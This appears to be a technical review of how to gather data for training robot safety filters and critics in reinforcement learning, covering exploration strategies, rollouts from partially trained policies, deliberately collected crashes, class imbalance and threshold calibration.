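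*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports an experiment in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A language model first learned to predict the results of moves, then learned to play through reinforcement learning. It ended up playing substantially worse when the first stage used random moves instead of moves from its own policy. However, the random version also replaced the model's reasoning with the same sentence at every step, so the moves may not explain the whole difference.

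Some evidence also favours random actions. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) used random walks through mazes to learn how places relate to one another in time, then planned long routes to chosen goals. The method worked with both position data and images, while most of the other methods tested had little or no success with the same kind of data. Results improved with longer walks and better coverage, and the larger maze needed more exploration. Planning can join short pieces together, as in the search for evasive turns in the walled room, provided the pieces reach every part of the maze.

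### Starting from varied states

An easy remedy in simulation is to keep the random actions but start them from many different places. Short walks started throughout a building can cover all of it, and starting a robot in mid-stride lets the data include trips that happen while walking. Restarts also solve combination locks, provided the collector can recognise which states are worth saving. If it saves the state after each correct choice and returns to it, it needs about four tries per choice, or 40 tries for a lock that would otherwise take a million.

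It also needs a way to get back to them. Go-Explore, a 2019 exploration method, does this by resetting the simulator's internal state. Endrawis and colleagues point out that this is not feasible with a real robot.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains its safety filter entirely inside a learned model of the dynamics, which stands in for the simulator. Some rollouts begin in ordinary starting states, and others begin in states taken from earlier rollouts that failed or earned a high reward. The failed rollouts show where the filter doesn't work yet, and the high-reward ones show where an overcautious filter would do the most harm. On a task of moving a cart to a goal while balancing a pole on it, using only ordinary starting states led to more failures and slightly lower returns. The test removed the failed and high-reward rollouts as sources of starting states at the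 same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Restarts inside a learned model can't reach places where the model has no data. In the cart task, the initial data lay far from the goal. The filter kept the cart within the region where the model was reliable, so the cart could reach the goal only after several rounds of real data collection had expanded that region.

### Holding each action for several steps

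Another small change is to repeat each randomly chosen action for several steps. If the robot on the line repeats each choice for 10 steps, it moves 10 units at a time. It then needs about 10² = 100 choices to get 100 units away, which takes 1,000 steps instead of 10,000.

Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, draw the length of each hold at random, with the probability of n steps proportional to 1/n². Most holds are short, but a few are very long. In the walled room, about one choice in 120 would be a hard left turn lasting at least 25 steps, compared with a chance of one in 850 billion when the robot chose afresh at every step. Dabney and colleagues tested the rule on four small tasks, including a grid of 23 by 23 cells, and found that it covered the states considerably better than ordinary random actions. The rule needs no simulator resets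 or training.

The method assumes that an action has much the same effect wherever the machine takes it. It makes a lock that opens after ten identical actions much easier to open, but a lock that needs left, right, left harder. Dabney and colleagues also expect poor results in mazes that change direction every few steps and in places where many obstacles end the episode. A robot can waste thousands of steps pushing against a wall. Holding one motor command would probably make a walking robot fall sooner, which would worsen the shortage of long episodes.

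Long holds may also harm the safety layer's learned model, as the held-action episodes of Dalal and colleagues did. Shorter holds with frequent changes should weaken the link between action and velocity, though Dabney and colleagues measured exploration, not the quality of a safety layer. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* compromises by using pink noise, a random signal whose successive values are similar but not identical, both alone and added to the current task policy's actions.

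### Seeking out new states

The collector can also reward the machine for reaching states it has rarely seen. This requires a measure of novelty, and counting visits doesn't work with images because almost every image is different. Random network distillation, a method from 2018, uses two neural networks instead. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on the states the machine has visited. The second network's error is low for familiar states and high for new ones, so it can serve as the reward.

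Endrawis and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning adapts slowly to this reward because what counts as new keeps changing. They trained a policy that can travel to any chosen state, and at the start of each episode they sent it to the most novel state in a sample from the replay buffer. In the toy task, it visited fewer different states per episode than random actions did, but far more of them were new. The benefit depended on choosing novel destinations, since the same policy did worse than random actions when sent to randomly chosen past states.

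They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that could push and flip a cube, with 300,000 recorded steps in each dataset. The data collected by seeking novelty covered more of the table and showed the cube's coloured faces more evenly. Networks trained on these data more accurately predicted the cube's position and which face was on top. Policies trained on them succeeded more often at pushing and flipping the cube.

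*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) reports similar results for a method that looks for informative transitions. The method's rollouts went farther from a fixed starting point than random actions did, and successive rounds of collection covered largely different areas. The best way to explore Four Rooms, a small grid world, was different from the best way to explore Push-T, which has more dimensions. The paper suggests that uniform random actions become less effective as the number of state and action dimensions grows.

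Pong and colleagues aim to cover all valid states evenly without knowing in advance which states are valid. They give each recorded state a weight of qᵅ, where q is its estimated frequency and α is negative, and sample the robot's goals in proportion to these weights. With α = −1, a state seen 10 times is as likely to become a goal as one seen 1,000 times. With α = −0.5, the more common state is still ten times as likely. Under certain conditions, repeating this process leads to uniform coverage. A real robot used the method to learn to open a door from camera images in about five hours, without a hand-designed reward.

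A learner rewarded for novelty can still stop exploring too early. In the two-lock problem from *PC-PG*, PPO with a novelty reward reached the end of one lock but found the best reward only about half the time, because it did not go back to explore the other lock. Dabney and colleagues found that a novelty reward lowered an agent's median score across 57 Atari games from 16.4 to 11.1 times the human level, even though it often helped on the games hardest to explore. These scores measure how well the agent learned to play, so they are only indirect evidence about the data it collected.

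Rewarding novelty causes a further problem for a safety layer because novelty is unrelated to danger. A crash is novel the first time it happens, so the reward can lead a real robot to crash. Once crashes are familiar, the same reward leads the robot elsewhere, even if the safety layer needs more examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

Jin and colleagues calculated how much data thorough exploration requires. Their method learns policies for reaching each state, then collects data by running these policies in random order. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and an allowed error of ε, any method needs at least roughly S²AH²/ε² episodes to guarantee enough data for every possible reward, and theirs comes close to this limit in S, A and ε. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) bases its lower bound on their construction. If the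 reward is known beforehand, the required number of episodes falls by a factor of S, which suggests that deciding what counts as a failure before collecting data could reduce the amount needed.

Deliberate exploration therefore avoids needing exponentially more data for longer action sequences, but it doesn't avoid the rapid growth in the number of states. S²A is 3 million for the walled room, which has 1,000 cells and three actions, and 3 trillion for a system with six variables and three actions.

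## What do rollouts from a partially trained policy add?

A system with six variables has too many states to explore evenly, but a robot doing a task visits only a small share of them. Running a partially trained version of the task policy concentrates the data on those states. Since the policy still fails often, the data also contain failures from the parts of the task the policy can reach.

### How to collect the data

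1. Train the task policy without the safety layer, either in simulation or on a real machine with a person ready to stop it.
2. Save a copy of the policy at regular intervals. Each copy is a checkpoint.
3. Choose one or more checkpoints and run each for many episodes from varied starting states, with random noise added to its actions.
4. Record every state, the action the machine carried out and the next state. Let each rollout continue until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time, then label its steps with the outcome.
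5. Train the safety layer on most of the rollouts and test it on the rest.

The log should record the action after noise is added, because that action led to the next state. If the policy proposes a left turn and the noise changes it to a right turn, a layer trained on the proposed actions would learn that turning left moves the robot to the right. The same problem arises later, when a safety layer changes the actions. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains its dynamics model on the corrected actions and its task policy on the proposed actions.

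The test in step 5 should use whole rollouts held out from training. Neighbouring steps of a rollout are nearly identical, so a layer can score well on a step just because the previous step was in its training data.

### Matching the data to the states met in use

Suppose a warehouse robot spends 20 percent of its working time in a narrow aisle, but only 0.1 percent of the randomly sampled data come from there. A safety layer that is wrong everywhere in the aisle and right everywhere else has an error rate of 0.1 percent on the data and 20 percent in use.

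The density ratio describes this mismatch. For a state s and an action a, it is

w(s, a) = p_use(s, a) / p_data(s, a),

where p_use is how often the pair occurs in use and p_data is how often it occurs in the data. In the aisle the ratio is 0.20 / 0.001 = 200. The two errors are related by

error in use = average over the data of w(s, a) × error(s, a),

which here gives 0.001 × 200 = 0.20. If the largest ratio anywhere is W, the error in use can be up to W times the error on the data. If the robot visits a region that the data miss completely, W is infinite and the error on the data gives no limit at all.

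If a partially trained policy spends 10 percent of its time in the aisle, the ratio falls to 2. The same faulty layer would show an error of 10 percent on the data, which the engineers would notice. Training would probably have removed most of that error anyway, because 10,000 of every 100,000 records would come from the aisle, instead of 100. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about learned value functions, which are generally more accurate where the data are dense.

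Someone who can estimate the ratio can also keep the random data and count each aisle record 200 times. This corrects the average but adds no information about the aisle. By a standard formula, a weighted set is equivalent to (Σw)² / Σw² ordinary samples. With 100 records of weight 200 and 99,900 of weight 0.8, the 100,000 random records are equivalent to about 2,500 records from actual use.

The ratio applies to pairs of states and actions, so it is still infinite for a sharp turn towards the shelves if the partially trained policy always drives down the middle of the aisle.

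### Why the policy should still be failing

A partially trained policy usually produces failures in fewer episodes than the finished policy does. A policy that fails in 20 percent of episodes needs about 5,000 episodes to produce 1,000 failures, while one that fails in 0.1 percent needs about a million. The finished policy would still provide the best data if only the density ratio mattered, because the ratio would be close to 1 everywhere.

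A very weak policy fails even more often, but almost always early in the episode. For example, a kitchen robot might have to find a pan, grip it, lift it, carry it and pour out the contents. If it fails at each stage with probability q, and a failure ends the episode, the share of episodes that fail during pouring is q(1 − q)⁴.

| Chance of failing at each stage | Episodes that complete the task | Episodes that fail while pouring | Episodes needed for 1,000 pouring failures |
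|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 0.009% | 11 million |
| 50% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 32,000 |
| 20% | 33% | 8.2% | 12,200 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.96% | 104,000 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 1.0 million |

The share peaks at q = 1/5, or 1/N for a task with N stages. For most values of N, a policy at that peak completes the task in about a third of its episodes. This is a rough guide, since real policies don't improve evenly. A robot may grip reliably but still spill the pan every time it pours. Counting failures at each stage is therefore more useful than measuring a single overall failure rate.

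### Learning from weaker agents

The calculation assumes that a failure by the partially trained policy is as informative as one by the finished policy. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of that assumption in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They trained a neural network to predict whether an agent would fail from a given starting situation. They used it to test agents rather than to correct actions, but they faced the same shortage of failures.

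In one of the two simulated tasks, an agent drives a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid starts in a random standing pose and must stay on its feet, failing if its head drops below 70 centimetres. After training for fewer than 300,000 episodes, the typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, collecting 100 failures would take 11 million episodes.

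Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by using episodes already recorded while the agents were learning, when failures were more common. Each record held the starting situation, how far training had progressed, the amount of noise if any was added for exploration, and whether the agent failed. The network learned to predict whether the agent failed from the rest of the record.

To find a failure of a finished driving agent, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks, ran the agent on the track with the highest predicted risk, and repeated both steps until the agent crashed. For the humanoid, they drew 10,000 poses each time. The table gives the expected number of episodes before the first failure, as a median over five agents.

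| Task | Random testing | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

They also reran the starting situations in which the humanoid agents had failed during training. Finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 episodes, and for one of the five agents, none of the old situations caused one. That agent had learned to handle every pose it had failed on but could still fall from others. A safety layer that memorised past failures would have the same weakness.

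Uesato and colleagues state their main assumption openly: earlier agents must fail in ways related to those of the final agent. They illustrate it with a simple case in which the probability of failure is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where x is the starting situation and θ describes the agent. The factor g gives the difficulty of the situation, and h the weakness of the agent. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it supplies 1,000 times as many examples of failure for learning g. The final agent fails too rarely for the network to learn its h well, but that doesn't affect the search, since multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

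Real failures won't factor this neatly. If an early agent falls because it can't balance, and the final one falls only when it trips while moving fast, then g has changed and the early data are of little use. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't sufficient when early and final failures look nothing alike.

In their two tasks, the early agents' failures were similar enough to the final agents' failures for the predictor to be useful. Besides finding single failures, they used the predictor to estimate each agent's overall failure rate, by sampling risky situations more often and weighting the results to correct for it. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 percent confidence, they needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, and 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000. If the predictor had assigned a very low risk to some common type of failure,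 those failures would have turned up rarely but with very large weights, and the estimates would have varied greatly. The estimates were stable, which suggests that the early agents had already failed in most of the ways the final agents did.

A safety layer compares a risk estimate with a fixed threshold, so the size of the estimate matters as well as the ranking. Uesato and colleagues note that their predictor typically overestimates risk because it learned from weaker agents. If it overestimates tenfold, a layer that blocks anything above 10 percent will block actions whose true risk is just over 1 percent. Recording how far training had progressed helps the network adjust, but only to the extent that it can extrapolate to an agent with very few recorded failures. The predictor also estimates the risk of a whole episode from its starting situation, while a safety layer has to estimate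 the risk of each action. Their results therefore support the choice of data, but they don't show that a safety layer trained this way would work.

### Choosing among checkpoints

A single checkpoint is the simplest source of data, but how long it was trained doesn't reliably predict how often it fails. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 humanoid checkpoints at even intervals, excluding the start of training, and tested each one 160,000 times. Reliability did not rise steadily, and the last checkpoint was not reliable. They suggest that failures had become so rare during training that the learning algorithm had little to correct.

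Measuring the failure rate directly is better, and it takes relatively few episodes when a policy still fails often. At a failure rate of 20 percent, 400 episodes give an estimate with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Reliable policies require many more episodes. When Uesato and colleagues tried to rank their 50 checkpoints by random testing, 36 of them never failed.

Rollouts from a single checkpoint also tend to repeat the same failures. If the policy always leans left before it falls, the data will contain thousands of falls to the left. Using several checkpoints adds variety and, in tasks with several stages, captures failures at different stages. For example, an early checkpoint fails to grip the pan, while a later one grips it but spills the contents. This takes little extra effort, because the training run produces the checkpoints anyway.

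Using the replay buffer takes even less effort, since it needs no new rollouts. It holds data from many versions of the policy, although many of its failures may be near-copies of one another. It helps to check a buffer's contents before relying on it, because many buffers have a fixed size and overwrite their oldest entries, so the data from the most useful stage of training may be gone. Some also store shuffled single steps without recording which episode they came from, which makes it hard to label a step with what happened later.

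Uesato and colleagues used a log of whole episodes but left out those from early in training, when the agents failed very often. They kept the last 150,000 of roughly 270,000 episodes for each driving agent and the last 200,000 of about 275,000 for each humanoid. They don't report results for other cut-offs, so these numbers are a reasonable starting point but not necessarily the best choice.

The finished policy is a poor source of failures, but its rollouts show which states the robot will visit and how often the safety layer would interrupt it there. A layer trained on a partially trained policy's failures may need a higher threshold when the finished policy controls the robot, and the finished policy's rollouts are the right data for setting that threshold.

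Sometimes only the finished policy is available, for example when it comes from another company. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) built a safety layer for a policy they treated as fixed. They point out that a competent policy may avoid many of the dangerous states a safety critic has to learn about. Their training data therefore mixed task-directed behaviour with random actions, deliberate avoidance and deliberate collisions.

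With the layer on, a simulated arm reaching past an obstacle had no collisions in 100 episodes, down from collisions in 70 percent of episodes without it, and the arm still reached its target every time. In the larger of two mazes, collisions fell from 65 to 41 percent of episodes. The layer kept learning after Chen and Nan switched it on, so these results don't isolate the effect of the mixed data.

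### A safety filter for a walking robot

Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), uses a partially trained policy to collect its first data. Its harder test is Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six action components. The robot fails if its torso tilts by more than 0.9 radians (about 52 degrees) or if its height leaves a fixed range. Staying below the upper height limit requires foresight, because if the robot jumps too hard, no action in the air can prevent the violation.

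The researchers trained an agent to step forward and keep its balance, then collected data with a partially trained version of it. They added pink noise to its actions and replaced every second action with a uniformly random one. The agent ran for 4 million steps without safety constraints. For the simpler cart-and-pole task, they used a hand-designed balancing controller and needed only 30,000 steps.

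Walker needs so much data because the method has to predict accurately what happens across all the actions the filter allows. In each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a flat boundary and allows everything on one side. The cart has a single action, a force between −1 and 1, so the boundary is just a number. If the filter requires a force of at least 0.2 and the policy proposes −0.5, the cart receives 0.2. For Walker, the boundary cuts through a six-dimensional space, so the method needs many different actions in each kind of state, but only around the states that the agent visits.

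Seven neural networks learn to predict the next state from these data. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so the method treats predictions as unreliable when the networks disagree strongly. In a check on the cart task, every state and action that the method classed as reliable had a prediction error below 0.01. The networks were also accurate well outside the region classed as reliable, so the classification was cautious.

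The filter learns inside this model by reinforcement learning. It gets 1 point for every step on which the robot stays in states that are both safe and reliably predicted. If the robot leaves them, whether by falling over or by entering states the model can't predict reliably, the filter loses 100 points and the simulated rollout ends. A further penalty discourages the filter from blocking actions unnecessarily. For Walker, 45 percent of the simulated rollouts start from states recorded between 20 and 100 steps before an earlier failure, when there is probably still time to avoid it.

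The filter then guards a new task policy while that policy learns from 40,000 steps in the real environment (here, the original simulator). Adding those steps to the dataset expands the region where predictions are reliable, and the cycle repeats with a new model, filter and policy.

Over 10 runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with. On the cart task, it had at most one failure. On Walker, it earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that penalises violations during learning, and less than a method that ignores safety.

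The failure counts exclude falls by the agent that gathered the initial 4 million steps without a filter. Anyone starting from scratch would therefore see more failures than the published curves show. The comparison between PPO-Lagrangian and another safety method is still fair, because both had the same number of practice steps before counting began.

The final Walker policy used a gait that did not occur in the initial data, so the filter had not confined the robot to copying the partially trained agent. But expansion was slower than on the cart task. Walker's reward started high and then stagnated, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* lists expansion in high-dimensional systems as a limitation of the method. The experiments varied the filter's design but not the source of the initial Walker data, so they can't show how much worse purely random actions would have been.

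### Limits of the method

Data from a policy can cover a narrow range of actions even when noise is added to them. Suppose a policy chooses a steering command of 0.8 in some state, and the safety layer must predict the effect of a command of 0. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, a command of 0 or less is eight standard deviations away and practically never occurs. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the largest that Uesato and colleagues used on the humanoid, it occurs about 2 percent of the time.

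Noise that strong also changes where the robot goes. The robot may fall before it reaches the later stages of the task, and reaching them is the reason to use a policy. Dyna-SAuR compromises by alternating random actions with the policy's actions. The random actions show what unusual commands do, while the policy's actions probably help the robot stay upright for longer.

The rollouts are also specific to the task the policy was learning. If a robot that walks on flat ground has to start climbing stairs, the density ratio can be as bad as it was for random data, and the layer may need new rollouts from a policy that has partly learned to climb. A layer trained on random data from a wide range of starting states is less accurate for any single task, but its data aren't biased toward one task.

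Finally, the policy must first run without protection, so collecting 1,000 failures means letting 1,000 accidents happen. These accidents matter little in simulation, where all the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, by Chen and Nan and with Dyna-SAuR took place. A real robot that takes 50 actions per second would have to move continuously for 22 hours to collect 4 million steps, and people would also need time to pick it up and repair it after each fall. Dyna-SAuR can start from existing logs instead, but only if they contain enough different actions for the model to make reliable predictions.

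## What do unsafe trajectories teach, and what do they cost?

A recorded crash directly labels only the state in which the robot crashed. A safety critic spreads that label to the preceding states.

### How one violation reaches earlier states

Let c be 1 if a state is a violation and 0 otherwise. The critic that Thananjeyan and colleagues use, which they took from *Learning to be Safe* (2020), satisfies

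Q(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) γ E[Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)].

Here E is an average over the possible next states and the actions that the policy in control would take there. An episode ends at its first violation, so the factor (1 − cₜ) removes everything after it, which keeps Q from exceeding 1. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, Q is the probability that a violation ever happens. If γ is smaller, a violation that is sure to happen k steps away gives Q a value of γᵏ.

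Suppose a log ends with a robot passing through states A, B and C and then hitting a wall. With γ = 0.8 and all risk estimates starting at zero, each round of training extends the nonzero estimates back by one state.

| Round | A | B | C | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |

If the log also contains a run in which the robot turned away at B and never crashed, turning away at B keeps a value of 0, while driving on has a value of 0.64. The safety layer needs that difference to choose between the two actions. Real training uses random batches and a neural network, so it takes many more rounds and the values are less tidy.

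The discount also determines how early the layer reacts. With γ = 0.8, a crash that is certain to happen in sixteen steps has a value of 0.03. A layer that intervenes above 0.3 would not act until five steps before the crash, which is much too late for the robot in the walled room. That robot would need a γ of about 0.93. Thananjeyan and colleagues used discounts from 0.5 to 0.85, and at their thresholds the recovery policy takes over two to eight steps before a violation that would otherwise be certain. They found that raising γ gives earlier warnings, but raising it too far spreads risk over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

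### Recovery RL: collecting crashes beforehand

Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately caused violations with simple hand-written controllers so that the critic could learn from them before the task policy started to learn. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the Object Extraction tasks, in which a gripper must lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise once it was close.

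| Task | Recorded transitions | With a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

These records only have to show ways of failing, not how to do the task well, so logs from other tasks in the same place would also work.

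The critic and the recovery policy train on these data first. Then the task policy starts learning, and at every step the critic estimates the risk of the action it proposes. If the estimate is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead, choosing actions only to lower that estimate. In the simpler version of the recovery policy, a network outputs the action directly. The other version learns to predict the robot's motion and plans several steps ahead to find a sequence of actions with low total risk. The critic and the recovery policy keep learning from what happens.

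Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its task successes by its violations, after adding one to both. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on a real cable-driven surgical robot. The robot had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, and each method had three runs.

All the competing methods with a critic had the same crash data, so these gains come from how Recovery RL uses the critic. An ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, shows the effect of the data themselves on the Object Extraction task. Recovery RL did much worse without training on the offline data. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after that training did far less harm. Cutting the offline data from 20,000 transitions to 1,000 barely affected performance, but it fell sharply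 with fewer than 1,000.

If the smaller set kept the same proportions, it contained about 18 violations. This result is encouraging for settings where each violation causes damage, but it comes from a single simulated task. The ablation also removed harmless transitions along with the violations, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the violations themselves.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations still happened. On Object Extraction, the recovery policy was already active in at least 95 percent of violations. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation, perhaps because the detection came too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active during any of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

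The data collection method may explain some of the failed rescues, because steering toward the nearest obstacle produces many collisions but few narrow escapes, and a recovery policy needs examples of escapes. The planning version did much better than the direct one on the two Object Extraction tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect this is because planning compensates for errors in the critic.

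### All safe, all unsafe

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the proportion of unsafe data in *FOSP*. Their agent learns a world model from camera images, and the model also predicts the cost of each situation, where cost counts contact with hazards. The agent then trains its policy largely on imagined rollouts inside that model. The standard dataset has 600 trajectories: 200 from a policy trained to be safe, 200 from a policy trained only for reward, and 200 from a random policy.

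The ablation varied the ratio of safe to unsafe trajectories over five settings, from all safe to all unsafe, while keeping the total at 600. The task was to drive a simulated robot to a series of goals among hazards. Each agent trained on the fixed data for a million steps, then in the simulator for another 800,000.

The agent trained only on safe data earned high rewards but often violated the constraints. Its world model's training data contained no cost above zero, so the model predicted zero cost everywhere, and the policy drove straight through the hazards. The agent trained only on unsafe data had low cost and low reward, because its world model predicted danger so often that the policy largely stopped pursuing the goals. An intermediate mixture of safe and unsafe data gave fairly high reward with almost no cost.

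Mixing random trajectories with safe data led to lower costs during offline training than safe data alone, and mixing them with unsafe data led to higher rewards than unsafe data alone. Using more of the standard mixture also helped, though the gains from 600 to 900 trajectories were smaller than those from 300 to 600.

FOSP has no separate safety layer, so the low reward after all-unsafe training only roughly indicates how many harmless actions a layer would block. The labels are also coarse, because "unsafe" refers to the policy that produced a trajectory, and many of the trajectory's steps can be harmless. The all-safe result is more likely to apply to safety layers, because a critic trained without recorded violations has no risk to propagate to earlier states. Seo and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in an actual safety filter. When they included fewer random trajectories,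 their data leaned towards safe states and the failure classifier became less accurate.

Too many failures in the training data can also hurt a filter. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter and a task policy together, found slightly worse safety when the policy did not learn to adapt to the filter. The paper suggests that the policy then proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the replay buffer and made a good filter harder to learn.

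An agent can also learn from failures what to do when it is already in trouble. FOSP trains its policy to earn reward without leaving the states from which it can stay safe and, when it is outside them, to keep violations low and get back to safety. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also argues that a policy's caution should depend on whether safety is still achievable in the current state. A dataset that covers only states where the agent can stay safe has no examples of how to recover.

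### Risk depends on who drives next

Suppose a delivery robot is rolling towards a parked car, with enough room to stop every time it brakes. A careless policy brakes 20 percent of the time. The other 80 percent of the time, it keeps rolling and hits the car.

With γ = 1, rolling on has a risk of 1 and braking has a risk of 0. The critic of the careless policy averages over what that policy does, so any action that brings the robot to this spot gets

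0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

A layer with a threshold of 0.3 would block the approach, even though the robot could still have stopped. If the car is parked beside the charging dock, the robot may never charge.

The critic of the best recovery policy replaces the average with a minimum:

Q*(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) γ E[minₐ Q*(sₜ₊₁, a)].

Now the approach has a risk of 0, because braking is available at the next step. Rolling on at the last moment still has a risk of 1, so the layer blocks that action and allows the approach.

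Both critics can learn from the same careless driving, as long as the log includes some braking, because each transition records where an action led, and that doesn't depend on who chose the action. Careless driving is more of a problem for a classifier trained on whole episodes, with every step labelled by how the episode ended, because those labels reflect both the danger of the situation and the carelessness of the driver. The classifier can't separate the two without other data.

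Taking the minimum also has a weakness, because it favors actions whose risk the critic underestimates. If ten actions all have a true risk of 0.5 and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate is about 0.35 on average. Errors are larger for actions missing from the log, so the action chosen as an escape may be one of these.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that learning from another policy's data can make a cost critic underestimate danger. It trains several critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which raises the estimate where the critics disagree. This makes the policy safer but rules out some acceptable actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and take the higher estimate.

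Finding the best recovery policy is also a problem. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers measuring danger by what an optimal policy would do, which would make the measure independent of the agent, but rejects this as impractical because finding a near-optimal policy can itself be intractable. Filters based on reachability try to approximate such a policy. *AnySafe* (2025), for example, learns the safety value and the fallback policy together inside a world model, where it can try evasive actions without risking a real failure, but the result is only as good as the model's predictions.

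*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared learned critics with the known correct answer for a simple system. The critic from *Learning to be Safe* correctly identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

The critic should model the fallback that will actually take over. If its estimates are based on perfect braking but the real fallback brakes late, the layer will allow approaches that end in a crash, which is worse than blocking harmless ones. Recovery RL comes close to this by updating its critic on the actions the robot carries out, whether they came from the task policy or the recovery policy. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a critic trained this way evaluates the filtered system rather than the task policy alone.

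The training data should include what the fallback does in dangerous states as well as what the task policy does. One way to record the fallback's behavior is to stop a rollout that is heading for a crash, hand control to the fallback and note whether it succeeds, repeating this from several points before the crash. *FAITH* reports that adding data generated by its backup policy improved safety.

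### When violations are rare

If one record in 1,000 shows a violation, a classifier that labels every record safe is right 99.9 percent of the time but never blocks anything.

The usual correction is to give both classes equal weight. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) averages the two classes separately, as Nakamura and colleagues do. With one violation in 1,000 records, each violation then counts as much as 999 safe records. A model that always predicts "safe" no longer scores well, because it gets one of the two classes entirely wrong.

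After balancing, a classifier that outputs a probability p gives the probability of a violation as if half of all records were violations. Multiplying the odds, p / (1 − p), by the natural odds of a violation, here 1 to 999, gives the odds at the natural violation rate.

| Prediction after balancing | Risk at the natural rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

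An engineer who wants to block actions with more than a 10 percent risk should therefore set the threshold at 99.1 percent on the balanced scale. Setting it at 10 percent would block every action with a risk above about 1 in 9,000, and the robot might hardly move.

The conversion assumes that violations in the data are like those that occur in use and differ only in how common they are. Deliberate crashes like those of Thananjeyan and colleagues may not be, since a robot steered straight at an obstacle fails differently from one that clips a corner on its way to a goal. The conversion also doesn't apply to classifiers that output a score whose sign separates safe from unsafe, rather than a probability, such as the one in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*. In both cases, it is better to set the threshold using ordinary rollouts held out from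 training.

A critic trained on single transitions needs different treatment. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, replaying crashes more often doesn't change the correct answer and only makes the network learn it sooner. But if a robot slips and crashes one time in ten on a wet floor, replaying each crash nine times as often makes crashes appear to happen half the time.

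Balancing the data adds no new examples of failure. The shortage of failures also makes test results imprecise. If 10,000 held-out records include ten violations and a classifier misses one of them, its measured miss rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The rates of wrong passes and wrong blocks are also worth reporting separately, because overall accuracy depends almost entirely on the safe records.

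No choice of weights helps if the network can't distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies filters that work on a world model's compressed description of the scene. When a safe and an unsafe state share one description, the filter has to treat them alike, so a filter set to accept almost no failures also rejects the safe state. Of the three designs the paper compares, the one with a separate network trained to describe safety confused the fewest states, rejected the fewest safe actions, and reached the most goals.

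### Paying for the failures

In simulation, a crash uses only computing time, and the collector can repeat it thousands of times from slightly different starting points. The quality of the labels depends on the simulator. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the log will contain runs where the robot stops in time from places where a real robot would slide into the wall.

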